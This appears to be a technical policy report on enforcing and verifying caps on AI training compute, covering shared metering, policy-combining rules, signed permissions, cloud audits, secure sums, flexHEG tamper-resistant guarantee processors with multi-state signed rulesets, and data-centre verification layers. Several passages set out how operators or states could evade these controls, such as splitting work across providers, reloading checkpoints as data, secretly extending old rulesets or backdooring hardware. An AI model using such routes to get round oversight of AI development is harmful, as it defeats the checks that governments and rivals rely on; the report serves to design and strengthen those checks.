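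Exaggerated demand is easier to discourage than understated use. The operators could charge for each block of compute, or reduce the next allocation of anyone who keeps returning blocks unspent. Understated use is harder to deal with because the operator owns the equipment that does the counting. Meters inside the chips would help if the chips' owners couldn't alter them. Without such meters, someone needs independent evidence of what a data centre has done, such as its power use or network traffic.

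Faster messages therefore add little accuracy once reports arrive every few minutes. A few honest operators can keep a shared total accurate to a fraction of a percent with ordinary engineering. If operators are dishonest, the error depends almost entirely on how much work they can hide.

### Combining several parties' policies

The operator has its own rules for which jobs can start, its two rivals may want a check on it, and a regulator may have further conditions. Each party can write its rules as a policy that software applies to the request, but the enforcement point needs a single decision on whether the job can start.

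XACML, an access-control policy standard from the industry body OASIS, separates decision points from enforcement points, as RFC 2753 does. It also has named rules for combining the answers of several policies. A policy can permit a request, deny it, not apply to it, or return an error. The table shows how four of the combining rules treat a request when three policies give different answers.

| XACML rule | Two permit, one denies | Two permit, one doesn't apply | None applies |
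|---|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Denied | Permitted | No decision |
| Permit-overrides | Permitted | Permitted | No decision |
| Deny-unless-permit | Permitted | Permitted | Denied |
| Permit-unless-deny | Denied | Permitted | Permitted |

Under deny-overrides, any party may refuse, but a party whose policy doesn't cover the request has no effect on the result. A designer can impose the stricter requirement that every party permit the request by nesting two of the standard rules. Deny-unless-permit, applied to each party's policy separately, turns anything other than a clear permission into a refusal. Deny-overrides then combines the results, so the job starts only if every party has permitted it.

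None of these rules counts votes, but a designer can still build a quorum of two out of three by requiring both members of a pair to permit and accepting any of the three possible pairs. For six out of nine there are 84 possible groups, so it would be simpler to write a new rule that counts votes, which the standard allows.

If any party may refuse a job, a company can hold up a competitor's most important training run without giving a reason. If approval takes two of the three operators, and the applicant counts as one, both rivals would have to object to block a run. Even that seems like a lot of power for two companies that would benefit from the delay. It would be safer for the operators to agree on the arithmetic in advance, so that a job starts whenever the remaining balance covers it. Votes and signatures would then be needed only to change the rules.

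A combining rule also can't correct the figures the policies use. If all three policies check a balance that is ten minutes old, they may all permit a job that no longer fits.

### Permissions that each site can check

Once the parties have agreed, they still have to tell each site what it may run. Two designs from 2026 do this with signed permissions that a site can check without contacting a central service. Both come from federated learning, in which several organisations, such as hospitals, train one model together while each keeps its data on its own computers.

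Fenoglio and Treleaven (2026), in *Auditable Session Admission for Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, put a gateway in front of the shared training session. Once enough of the organisations have approved the session, their administrators issue signed tokens to the participants. A token names the session, the holder, the actions that the holder may take and an expiry time. It can also set conditions, such as a limit on the number of training rounds. When a request arrives, the gateway does the following:

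1. It checks the token's signature and expiry time.
2. It checks that the token allows this action in this session.
3. It checks a second signature, which the holder makes afresh for each request, so that a stolen token is useless without the holder's secret key.
4. It permits or denies the request and records the decision, with a reason that an auditor can examine later.

The researchers built a prototype and tested it on a small task, recognising handwritten digits. Over 1,000 requests, the median time for a full check was 0.261 milliseconds, nearly all of it spent verifying the two signatures. The gateway ran on one otherwise idle machine, and the figure excludes the time to save the records to disk. A busy system would be slower, but an operator that asked permission every ten minutes would not notice a check a thousand times slower.

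Fenoglio and Treleaven (2026), in *Federated Computing as Code (FCaC)*, apply the same idea to any computation that crosses organisational boundaries. A site can check some rules using only the signed permission, the request and the current time. For example, a hospital might let a clinic train on a particular dataset for one study until a set date. Other rules, including quotas and rate limits, depend on records that keep changing, and the design leaves these to each site.

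A signed permission can't enforce a shared compute cap by itself, because the cap depends on records at several sites. Each site checks the permission without using shared records, so every site gives the same answer. If an operator presented a permission for 10²⁴ FLOP at three sites, all three could accept it, and the operator would get 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The issuer can prevent this by naming a single site in each permission, and that site then has to subtract the compute used from the permitted amount. These permissions could carry fixed shares or expiring allowances, but somebody would still have to decide how much to issue.

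Fenoglio and Treleaven did not intend either design to cap AI compute. They intended the gateway for honest organisations that make mistakes, such as misconfigured accounts and forgotten exceptions. An operator that controls both the gateway and the chips behind it could run jobs that bypass the gateway. The designs also don't cover how to cancel a permission mid-session.

### A customer with several cloud providers

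A limit on customers divides the counting in a different way, because the party under the limit is no longer the one that runs the meter. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose "compute provisioning audits", in which cloud providers work out how much compute each customer has used. The formula is:

compute in FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

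Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' full speed that the customer's work achieves. The provider takes the other figures from its billing records and its logs of which machines it assigned to whom. It adds up each customer's jobs, compares the result with the total chip-hours it billed, and reports to the Bureau of Industry and Security or an approved auditor twice a year.

Suppose a customer rents 2,000 H100s from each of three providers for 90 days and runs them at 40 percent of full speed. Each provider calculates:

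10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds × 2,000 = 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Each of the three providers supplies less than the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but together they supply 1.9 × 10²⁵. The customer could also use the providers one after another, saving the partly trained model at the first and continuing at the second, so providers would have to compare past use as well as current bookings.

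Utilisation is the least certain figure. A provider that can't measure it may estimate it from power use or assume a standard value. If the provider assumes 40 percent and the customer achieves 50, the provider undercounts the customer's compute by a fifth. A regulator could assume 100 percent to catch every customer over the limit, but this would also flag many who were well under it.

Avellar and Grunewald think the audits would probably need a platform on which providers share information about customers. Their model is Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, which lets American banks voluntarily share information about suspected money laundering and terrorist financing, and protects them from lawsuits over the sharing if they follow the rules. A bank that sees one odd transfer can ask another bank whether it has seen related ones.

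The comparison is useful but inexact, because banks share information about activity that already looks suspicious. A customer that divides its work carefully may look ordinary to every provider, so none has a reason to ask the others about it. To detect such customers, providers would have to routinely exchange usage figures for every customer above some size. Avellar and Grunewald suggest limiting the audits to customers in high-risk countries that exceed a set number of chip-hours per quarter, which would exclude most businesses. That threshold would have to be well below the limit the audits are meant to enforce, or customers could stay under it by adding one more provider.

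Providers also have to know when two accounts belong to the same customer. Under know-your-customer checks, which banks use to verify identity, they would collect a customer's registration number, the names of its owners and directors, and its intended use of the chips. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers and their foreign resellers verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one of them trained a very large model. The proposal covered only foreign customers, so an American developer could have divided its work among providers without any of them having to verify its identity.

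Avellar and Grunewald rate the audits as moderately effective, meaning that a sophisticated customer could still evade them. They also classify the audits as new, since nobody uses them to enforce export controls, and the system of approved auditors they envision doesn't exist yet. Their paper appeared in September 2026, two months before the American rule on remote access. The paper's formula gives total work, but the rule limits speed, so an audit for the rule would have to report the number of chips available to each customer at any one time. Providers already have that figure, and it doesn't require a guess about utilisation.

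Audits are weakest when the customer and the provider are the same company. Google, for example, trains its models in its own data centres. It would be reporting on itself, and an auditor would have no bill to a separate customer to check the figures against. The three operators in the opening example would be in the same position.

Twice-yearly reports are also too infrequent to enforce a cap while work is under way, though they may be enough to penalise a customer afterwards. In six months, three operators that each perform 10²⁰ operations per second could together perform about 47 times their joint cap of 10²⁶ operations.

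### Secrecy and competition law

Operators have good reasons not to publish their compute use. A sudden rise may show that a new model is in training, and a fall may show that training has finished or that a run has failed. Cloud providers also have reason to keep their lists of large customers private, because a competitor could offer those customers lower prices.

Competition law makes sharing even riskier. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, including those that limit production, technical development or investment. A compute cap agreed among rival AI developers could fall under all three. The treaty allows exceptions for agreements whose benefits outweigh the harm, but the companies would have to prove that theirs qualified.

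American courts usually treat an agreement among competitors to restrict output as illegal without weighing its benefits. A court might apply a more lenient test to a cap on compute, because compute is something developers use rather than a product they all sell, but few companies would want to risk a lawsuit to find out. They would be much safer if a government imposed the cap by law, because they would be obeying a rule rather than making a private agreement.

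Sharing figures can break the law even if nobody agrees to a limit. Until 2023, the American antitrust agencies had guidance on surveys in which competitors pooled data on their prices and costs. It was written for health care but widely used elsewhere. The agencies would not normally object if a third party ran the survey, the data were more than three months old, at least five companies contributed, and no company's data made up more than a quarter of any figure. Three equal operators exchanging ten-minute reports would fail every condition except the first. The withdrawal of the guidance left companies less certain about what they may share.

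### Adding up without revealing the parts

Cryptography can reduce how much operators need to share, because they can compute a total without showing each other their own figures. In the simplest method, each operator splits its figure into random pieces. Suppose the cap is 100 units of 10²⁴ FLOP, and operators A, B and C have used 40, 25 and 20 units. Each operator picks three pieces whose sum ends in the three digits of its own figure (040 for A), keeps one, and sends one to each of the others.

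| | Piece for A | Piece for B | Piece for C | Last three digits of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's use | 612 | 155 | 273 | 040 |
| B's use | 301 | 480 | 244 | 025 |
| C's use | 77 | 590 | 353 | 020 |
| Total of the pieces received, last three digits | 990 | 225 | 870 | 085 |

Each operator adds the pieces in its column and announces only the last three digits of the result. The three announcements, 990, 225 and 870, add up to 2,085, and the last three digits of that sum give the total use, 85 units. The pieces that A received from B and C look random, so A cannot use them to work out how much B or C used individually. Researchers at Boston University have used a method of this kind to calculate pay gaps across many employers without seeing any one employer's payroll.

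With only three operators, the total reveals a lot about individual usage. A can subtract its own 40 units and learn that B and C used 45 between them. If A and B share their figures, they can work out C's exactly. Repeating the sum every ten minutes would also show when a rival had paused. The operators could instead use a more elaborate calculation that reveals only whether the total has passed 100 units, which is all they need to know to enforce the cap. It takes more messages and computing, but the extra load would be small for three numbers every ten minutes.

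Hidden figures are harder to check. If C enters 10 instead of 20, the total is 75 and nobody can see which entry is wrong. To guard against this, each operator could publish a scrambled version of its figure that it can't alter later. An auditor could then pick some operators at random, ask them to unscramble their figures, and compare those figures with their meters and electricity bills. Rivals would never see the figures, but every operator would have to trust the auditor.

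Cloud providers could use a related method to find the customers they have in common. Each would scramble its list of customer identifiers so that the providers can detect matches without reading the rest of the lists. They would then add up compute only for the shared customers. This works only if the providers hold the same identifier for a customer, so a company that rents through two subsidiaries would go undetected until someone traces both to the same parent.

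## Rules signed by several states and enforced on every chip

A secret sum of several operators' compute is only as reliable as the operators' own meters. Under a proposed remedy called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), a small processor sealed in the same case as each AI chip would measure and control that chip. Rival states would all check the processor's design, and it would accept new rules only if several of those states had signed them.

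David Dalrymple developed the original concept. An early memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), argued that governments can impose safety rules on AI only if they can be sure that nobody can flout them. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned a three-part report on the idea. The overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), describes Dalrymple's first version, in which chips would enforce the rules entirely by themselves and nobody would need to know where the chips were. Petrie and colleagues dropped parts of this as infeasible, because a chip can't detect malicious intent and nobody would trust a new kind of seal without occasional inspections, which require a register of who owns each chip.

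### What the guarantee processor can observe and block

The *guarantee processor* is a small general-purpose processor with a published design. It sits between the AI chip and the rest of the data centre, and a tamper-resistant enclosure surrounds both. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, list the evidence it could use:

| Evidence | What it can reveal | Weakness |
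|---|---|---|
| The chip's memory | The model's structure; snapshots for a later audit | An attacker may be able to falsify readings that pass through other components |
| Instructions sent to the chip | The calculations requested | Useful only if the chip really carries them out |
| Network traffic | How chips divide a job among themselves | Shows little of the work inside each chip |
| Performance counters | Number of operations, memory use | Makers built them for debugging, not security |
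| Power use | The type of workload; unusual activity | Hard to fake, but only indirect evidence |

A single chip in a huge training run may appear to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication. Petrie and Aarne therefore prefer to put the guarantee processor on the only path by which data can enter or leave the chip, a position they call an interlock. The network card is a promising place for it because operators can replace the card without redesigning the AI chip. If the guarantee processor also holds the keys to encrypted traffic between chips, it can limit the size of a cluster. Encrypting all the fast traffic between H100s would take roughly 3 percent of their computing power.

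To count the FLOP behind a model, the processors would keep a shared record:

1. When a chip starts with empty memory, its guarantee processor takes a new session number and sets its count to zero.
2. It counts the operations that its own chip performs.
3. Whenever it sends data to another chip, it attaches a log of every chip whose work could have contributed, with a count for each.
4. The receiving processor adds any new entries to its own log. Where both logs list the same chip, it keeps the higher count.

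Keeping a separate entry for each chip prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip kept only one running total, A would add B's 3,000, which already includes A's 2,000, to its own total and get 5,000. The log has 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the true total of 3,000. A log covering a million chips would be about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the traffic in a training run.

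The guarantee processor can then block any operation that would take a run past its limit. A developer might try to evade the limit by saving a half-trained model, reloading it as "training data" and starting a new count. Petrie and Aarne suggest allowing large amounts of outside data only after an auditor confirms that people produced it or a waiting period has passed. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP and a three-month wait, a developer who wanted 10²⁷ FLOP would need ten runs and at least 27 months of waiting between them.

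This log covers one model, but a cap shared by rival operators covers everything they run. To account for all of it, Petrie and colleagues propose adding up signed receipts for all the work in a data centre and checking the total against the centre's full capacity. The three rivals from the earlier examples could feed these totals into a secret sum, and a rival would have to defeat its own sealed hardware to enter a false figure.

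The method misses some risks even when the hardware works. A chip that searches a program for security flaws performs the same calculations whether its user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them. A developer can also train several smaller models, each under the limit, and combine them into one system outside the sealed devices. Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to perform worse than a single large model, so they propose setting the limits somewhat lower.

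Owners and governments could use the same device in different ways. In a verification-only scheme, the device signs claims such as "this model took less than 10²⁶ FLOP" but blocks nothing, so other states have to punish violations by other means. Under a ruleset, it blocks forbidden work automatically. An owner could also make a binding commitment by locking its own chips to a rule for a fixed period, and rivals could confirm that the owner can't back out. Two rivals who distrust each other could take turns committing a few chips at a time, so that neither takes a large risk by going first.

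### The enclosure and the state of development

A scheme that only verifies compliance needs an enclosure that shows signs of tampering, because inspectors can act on the evidence later. To enforce a ruleset, the enclosure would also have to disable the AI chip before an owner who no longer cares about detection could open the case and remove the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne discuss capacitors that send a destructive voltage through the chip, millions of tiny one-way switches that ruin its circuits, and a reactive coating that burns the circuits.

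Companies already sell small security processors in enclosures of this kind. Petrie and Aarne count four devices, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under the American FIPS 140 standard. But an AI chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so its enclosure has to let air or liquid through while keeping tools out. Petrie and Aarne think states could probably break the best current enclosures, though nobody outside government can say how much that would cost per device.

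Developers have demonstrated parts of the design. Petrie and Aarne mention one flexHEG prototype, which takes detailed power measurements from outside the chip. Such measurements could help check an operator's claims, but a device that only measures power can't block a job. In April 2026 Ansari still listed the guarantee processor among mechanisms with no working prototype. On the forum LessWrong, jonathan h advertised engineering jobs at TamperSec, which is developing tamper-detecting enclosures for AI hardware, but the advertisement is weak evidence of a working product. Companies or governments may have built more than they have published. No law or treaty requires guarantee processors.

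### Signing a new rule

A fixed rule would soon be out of date, but whoever can change the rules controls the chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose giving this power to a few *approvers*, which would probably be major states or groups of states. During assembly, the manufacturer would load each approver's public key into the guarantee processor. A rule change would then go as follows:

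1. The approvers agree on a new ruleset, and each signs the same file. The file includes a lifetime, for example three months.
2. The operator installs the file. The guarantee processor checks the signatures, counts each approver only once, and accepts the file if all of them have signed.
3. A clock inside the enclosure runs until the lifetime ends.
4. Before then, the operator must install either a newer ruleset or an extension of the current one. An extension needs signatures from only a majority of the approvers.
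5. If the operator installs neither, the chip locks down. In some versions it switches instead to a *baseline ruleset*, a short permanent list of uses that nobody can forbid.

If installed rules had no expiry date, an operator could avoid a stricter rule by never installing it. Because chips cannot return to an earlier version, a state could also wait until its rivals had installed the new one, and then be the only state still able to do what the new rules forbid.

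Because rulesets expire, the approvers have some of the power of a regulator that issues licences. A regulator can single out a chip's owner because each licence names one chip, but a ruleset normally applies to everyone, so an approver that lets it lapse also stops its own chips.

### Three blocs and one ruleset

Suppose blocs A, B and C are the approvers. A new ruleset needs all three signatures, and an extension needs two. To find out who can block either decision, let n be the number of approvers and k the number of signatures needed. If b approvers refuse, n − b remain, and the decision fails if that is too few:

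n − b < k, so b > n − k

If a decision needs k of n signatures, it takes at least n − k + 1 signers to block it, so any four of nine regulators could block a licence that needed six signatures. Aarne and Petrie give n − k, which is one too few. A thief needs k signing keys to change the rules, and if accidents destroy n − k + 1 keys, nobody can change the rules again.

In the three-bloc example, all three blocs must sign a new ruleset, so any one of them can block it. If A refuses to sign a stricter limit on training, B and C can't impose it. The most risk-tolerant bloc therefore decides how strict the rules can get, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge.

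A can't shut down the chips alone, because B and C can extend the current rules without it. This matters most if A has secretly found a way to bypass the guarantee processors on its own chips. Without extensions, A could refuse every update, and its rivals' chips would lock down while its own kept running. Two blocs acting together can still threaten a shutdown, because an extension needs two of the three signatures. B and C could threaten to withhold their signatures from both updates and extensions until A shares its best models.

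Two blocs can also cheat by secretly extending an old ruleset. Suppose the old ruleset allows training runs of up to 10²⁶ FLOP, and all three blocs sign a new one with a limit of 10²⁵. A and B then sign an extension of the old ruleset and install it in some of their data centres. The extension has two valid signatures, and the chips there cannot detect that a newer ruleset exists. At 40 percent of full speed, 100,000 H100s take 29 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, so A and B could complete three runs at the old limit during one three-month extension, while C obeyed the new limit.

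Changing the number of signatures needed for an extension makes one of these problems easier and the other harder:

| Signatures needed for an extension | Blocs needed to shut down the chips | Blocs needed for a secret extension |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 3 |

The last two columns add up to four for three approvers, and to n + 1 for n approvers, so no quorum can solve both problems. A two-of-three quorum is a reasonable compromise if the blocs are true rivals, but a poor one if two of them are allies.

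Aarne and Petrie suggest further remedies. Each chip could sign a report stating which ruleset it is running, and C could demand these reports from every registered chip. But A might claim that a shipment of chips was lost at sea when it had moved them to a hidden data centre. If the chips also needed individual licences, the authorities could refuse to license the missing ones, though this would bring back the power to target particular owners.

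Another remedy is to keep each approver's signing key inside a separate guarantee processor. The processor would number everything it signed and would not sign two rulesets or extensions for overlapping periods. A and B could not then sign a secret extension alongside the new ruleset. The protection would fail if an approver had kept a copy of its key elsewhere, so the processor would have to generate the key itself and never release it. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

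### Voting, vetoes and ratchets

The approvers could also settle their disagreements under other arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who can stop a new rule | What happens if nobody agrees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All approvers sign; a majority can extend | Any one approver | The old rules continue if a majority extends them | The most risk-tolerant approver limits how strict the rules can be |
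| k-of-n voting | Any n − k + 1 votes | Depends on the quorum for extensions | A large enough group can write rules against one state |
| Deliberate veto, with no extensions | Any one approver | The chips lock down | One approver can stop the whole industry |
| Ratchet: rules can only become looser | Each user, by keeping the old version | The old rules continue | Nobody can add a restriction or force a security fix |

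**Voting.** With a quorum of six out of nine, six states could slow a type of chip that only a seventh uses, perhaps to make the seventh share technology. A major state would probably insist on enough votes to block this, which would in effect make it an approver. But Aarne and Petrie argue that a large majority might need to restrain one state that was gaining too much power. States might accept that if none could predict which of them would be the target.

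**Deliberate vetoes.** Frontier AI could affect everyone, so some people might want its development to stop unless every major power agrees to continue. A lock-down would then be intentional. It would be easier to accept if it covered only chips used to develop new models. Hospitals and power companies could keep running finished models on other chips, whose baseline ruleset would block development work.

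Under a ratchet, rules can only become looser, so users needn't fear that a later update will force them to report to a foreign government. The approvers could create a ratchet by making updates voluntary, because users would install only those that gave them more freedom. The first ruleset would have to be very strict, since it could never be tightened. Aarne and Petrie imagine a serious AI accident after which governments ban all runs above a moderate size and then add exceptions for work that proves safe. Without such an accident, few buyers would accept chips that started out so restricted.

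A baseline ruleset can reduce the harm from any of these deadlocks. It might always allow small clusters, or models that the authorities have permanently approved. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. But if no later update can remove these permissions, flaws in them can't be fixed. If someone finds a way to join many "small" clusters into a large one, the loophole will remain for the life of the chips.

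### Hardware that rivals can trust

A signature scheme is useless if the state that makes the guarantee processors can hide a backdoor in them. Governments could start from open designs for security chips, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which anyone can examine. Examination may not be enough, since experts have long suspected the US National Security Agency of planting subtle weaknesses in two published encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that suspicious states design some parts together from scratch and justify each choice to one another. The enclosure probably needs this most, because engineers can prove mathematically that some software is correct but can't do the same for a physical barrier.

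States that can't work together could build *paired processors*. Bloc A and bloc B would each make a guarantee processor to the same specification, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in A's processor would achieve nothing unless B's had the same one. A third country could trust the pair if it was confident the two blocs weren't colluding. Aarne and Petrie suggest the duplication might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5 percent to 10 percent of the chip's price.

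Pairing processors from two makers makes it harder to break the rules secretly but easier to sabotage the chips, because either maker could shut them down by making its processor's output differ from the other's. With three processors, the device could follow the majority. The circuit that compares the outputs also needs protection, perhaps from two enclosures, one inside the other, with each bloc making one. Alternatively, each bloc could build the enclosures for the other's chips, since it would want them to be strong. Having each bloc build the other's processors wouldn't work, because it could hide a flaw that let it restrict its rival's chips.

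A good design doesn't protect anyone if the factory builds something else. Aarne and Petrie propose cameras and resident staff from each bloc in the factories, tamper-evident packaging, and tests by someone other than the manufacturer. Chips would go to laboratories and customers at random, so that a saboteur couldn't direct an altered batch to a chosen buyer. Inspectors would also take perhaps one finished device in a thousand, attack it, and compare detailed images of its circuits with the published design. The published design gives them a reference even if every chip in a batch has the same alteration.

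If a saboteur slips n altered devices into production and inspectors sample each device with probability p, the chance that they pick at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1,000 devices have been altered and inspectors sample one device in 1,000, the chance that they pick at least one altered device is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. A footnote by Aarne and Petrie gives the same figure but describes the formula as the chance that inspectors pick none, which is about 37 percent. To raise the chance of picking at least one to 95 percent, inspectors would have to sample three devices in 1,000. They would also have to recognise the alteration when they examined the device in the laboratory.

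Sampling works well against a secret training run, because if the run needed 100,000 altered chips, the sample would almost certainly include some of them. It is nearly useless against model theft. Aarne and Petrie note that one compromised device may be enough to copy a powerful model, and a sample of one in a thousand would miss a single altered device 99.9 percent of the time. Operators would still need other protections for their models.

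### Whether the states would stay in the agreement

A state could also decide to break the agreement openly or secretly and race ahead. Aarne and Petrie examine this choice with a simple model of two equal powers. If both cooperate, each gets a value of 1. If one defects, the other responds by racing too. The race may then end in a catastrophe, such as a war or a loss of control over AI, which gives both sides 0. Otherwise one side wins and the loser gets 0. The model has three quantities:

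- U is the value of winning the race, compared with 1 for cooperation.
- p is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe.
- q is the chance that the first state to defect wins, if there is no catastrophe.

Cooperation is stable if defecting has a lower expected value:

U × (1 − p) × q < 1

Aarne and Petrie use U = 1.5 and p = 10 percent as their example. Cooperation is then stable if q is below 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9), or 74 percent. They think that guarantee processors could reveal a violation quickly enough to keep the first defector's chances below that. Other values give very different answers:

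| Value of winning (U) | Chance of catastrophe (p) | Cooperation is stable if the defector's chance of winning is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 5 | 10% | 22% |

In the last row, a state would prefer to race even if defecting first gave it no advantage and its chance of winning was only 50 percent, so faster detection wouldn't keep it in the agreement. Aarne and Petrie say that U would be between 2 and 10 if states valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount, and close to 1 if they mainly wanted to keep what they have. They chose 1.5 as a reasonable balance, but nobody has measured governments' actual preferences. For the risk of catastrophe, they cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers by Grace and colleagues, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5 percent chance of an outcome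 as bad as human extinction.

If the danger, p, is high enough, no head start makes defection worthwhile. Setting q to 1 gives the condition p > 1 − 1/U, a threshold of 33 percent when U is 1.5. The paper prints this condition as p > 1/U, which is correct only when U is 2. When U is 10, the printed condition would make cooperation safe at any risk above 10 percent, but the model requires a risk above 90 percent.

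A state that is ahead has less reason to join. With U at 1.5 and an 80 percent chance of winning, it would join only if it estimated the risk of catastrophe at more than 17 percent. Aarne and Petrie suggest that its rival could make the agreement more valuable to it by offering concessions.

They also list the model's limits. The model counts losing to a rival as no better than a catastrophe, although most governments would rather lose power to other people than see everyone killed. If losing had a value of 0.25, the 74 percent threshold would fall to 69 percent. The model also limits a state to cooperating or defecting, though it might instead refuse one inspection or do a little forbidden research. It also leaves out the possibility that a state with a very large lead could slow down and make the race safer.

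The model also gives a reason to prefer verification to automatic enforcement. If a state breaks a verification-only agreement, its rivals can drop the restrictions on the same day. Under a ruleset, a state that secretly found a way around the guarantee processors could gain a lead while its rivals' chips were still locked to the old limits. Aarne and Petrie conclude that a verification-based agreement would probably be more stable. A ruleset would be better if a few hours of unrestricted computing could do irreversible harm, but they don't find that plausible at present.

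### Cost, existing chips and concentrated power

Petrie and Aarne guess that buyers would accept an extra cost of 1 to 2 percent in ordinary conditions, 5 percent to comply with regulations, and 20 percent if the idea had strong high-level support. These are targets, and nobody has priced a finished device. They could be hard to meet because nobody should open a sealed enclosure to make repairs. At the rate of hardware faults in Meta's Llama 3.1 run, a sealed rack of 72 chips would have about 48 faults in five years. If a tenth of those put a chip out of service, the rack would lose about five chips and would need about 7 percent more chips at the start to keep its full capacity. Smaller enclosures would waste fewer good chips when one failed, but engineers would have to fit them more closely to each type of chip.

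Chips already in use are a bigger problem. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantee processors would displace the others in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after manufacturers started work. If work started at the end of 2026, this would happen between autumn 2030 and late 2034. They had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027. Their faster option is to add the processor to existing servers, for example in the network card, which might take 2 to 4 years if the processor proved simple to integrate.

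For the chips that remain, Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on manufacturers' records, inspections of data centres, and a recall of some chips to add the new hardware. They would probably exempt gaming chips, which are hard to gather in large numbers without attracting attention. Better algorithms will make these leftover chips more capable each year. Aarne and Petrie reply that the same algorithms also help the largest developers, who would stay ahead and could use their stronger models for defence. This reply seems adequate for managing competition at the frontier, but it doesn't help if the aim is to keep everyone below a fixed level of capability.

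The most serious objection is that a few governments would control the world's most powerful computers. Aarne and Petrie reply that requiring several rivals to sign makes it hard for any one government to abuse the system, and that personal devices should never contain the enforcement hardware. They add that a verification-only scheme gives governments no new power to restrict anyone, because a chip's owner can refuse to verify a claim. But a government that can jail the owner or cut off their supply of chips can force them to verify it, and guarantee processors would make the result more reliable.

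A quorum also protects its members much better than it protects anyone else. Three blocs could easily agree on a rule that kept a fourth country's AI industry small. Aarne and Petrie suggest giving smaller states a joint signature, and think some large companies might be able to negotiate votes. Dalrymple's original version would have gone further, with permanent rules that barred future rulesets from adding surveillance or remote off-switches. To enforce those rules, engineers would have to define a "backdoor" precisely enough for a chip to detect one in any future update. They would also have to write the check without errors, since nobody could correct it later.

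## Checking a data centre whose chips the verifier does not trust

Guarantee processors would take years to spread, and millions of AI chips already run without them. In the meantime, a verifier may have to check an ordinary data centre. The operator claims its chips did only the work it declared, such as answering customers' questions with a particular model. The verifier trusts neither the operator nor the chips, which the operator owns and a rival state may have designed. The operator won't hand over its models, code or customer data, because a rival could profit from stealing them.

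Signed reports from the chips would help if the verifier could believe them, but recent security research has weakened confidence in this kind of attestation when the owner physically holds the device. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) add in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that makers of fast chips rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their designs, and that flaws in the circuits usually can't be repaired after manufacture. Replacing four million H100s instead, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion. Much of the recent work is therefore on finding evidence that doesn't come from the operator's chips.

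### From chip logs to six layers

Yonadav Shavit described an early scheme in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would log traces of their work, and a verifier would later re-run random pieces of the declared training and compare the results with the logs. The verifier could do this on machines it trusted, but the logs would still come from the operator's chips.

Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, kept both ideas and added other sources of evidence. They divide verification into four questions:

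1. Did the operator really do the work it declared?
2. Did that work comply with the rules?
3. Did the chips in known data centres do anything else?
4. Does anyone have a large data centre that they haven't declared?

The fourth question needs other methods because a site equivalent to 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), has no distinctive power signature from outside.

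A layer, in this scheme, is a set of similar methods that could eventually answer all four questions without help from the other layers. There are six:

| Layer | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The most direct view of the code and data that the chip uses | Relies on the chip's maker and on hardware in the owner's hands |
| Network taps | A record of the data that chips or servers exchange, made by separate devices | The most complete taps require new networking hardware beside the chips |
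| Analogue sensors | Readings such as power use, which bypass the operator's software | They give only an imprecise measure of computing |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff, with little new technology | Depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions that may expose a violation nobody meant to reveal | Some people lie well |
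| National intelligence | Evidence gathered without the operator's cooperation | Other countries can't easily check it |

The three layers that rely on people could start soonest. Meta listed 529 contributors to its Llama 3 models, any of whom might report a violation, though developers may need fewer people as AI takes over more of the work. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could bypass the three technical layers until engineers solve a long list of problems.

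Several layers make cheating harder because the cheater has to defeat all of them, and defeating the technical ones requires people who might reveal the cheating. But an operator can choose which of the four questions to cheat on, so thorough checks on declared work are of little use if nobody can tell what the chips did the rest of the time.

### Re-running declared work

During training, an operator regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model. The verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints at random, loads the first, repeats the declared training on the declared data, and checks whether the result matches the second. For a model that answers customers, the verifier regenerates a random sample of its answers.

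Baker and colleagues suggest doing this in a *trusted cluster*, a small data centre that both sides guard. The verifier supplies and operates the machines, so it can trust the results. The operator controls everything that leaves the building, so it can send its models in and let only a short verdict out. It can block hidden radio signals with metal shielding and search staff for storage devices.

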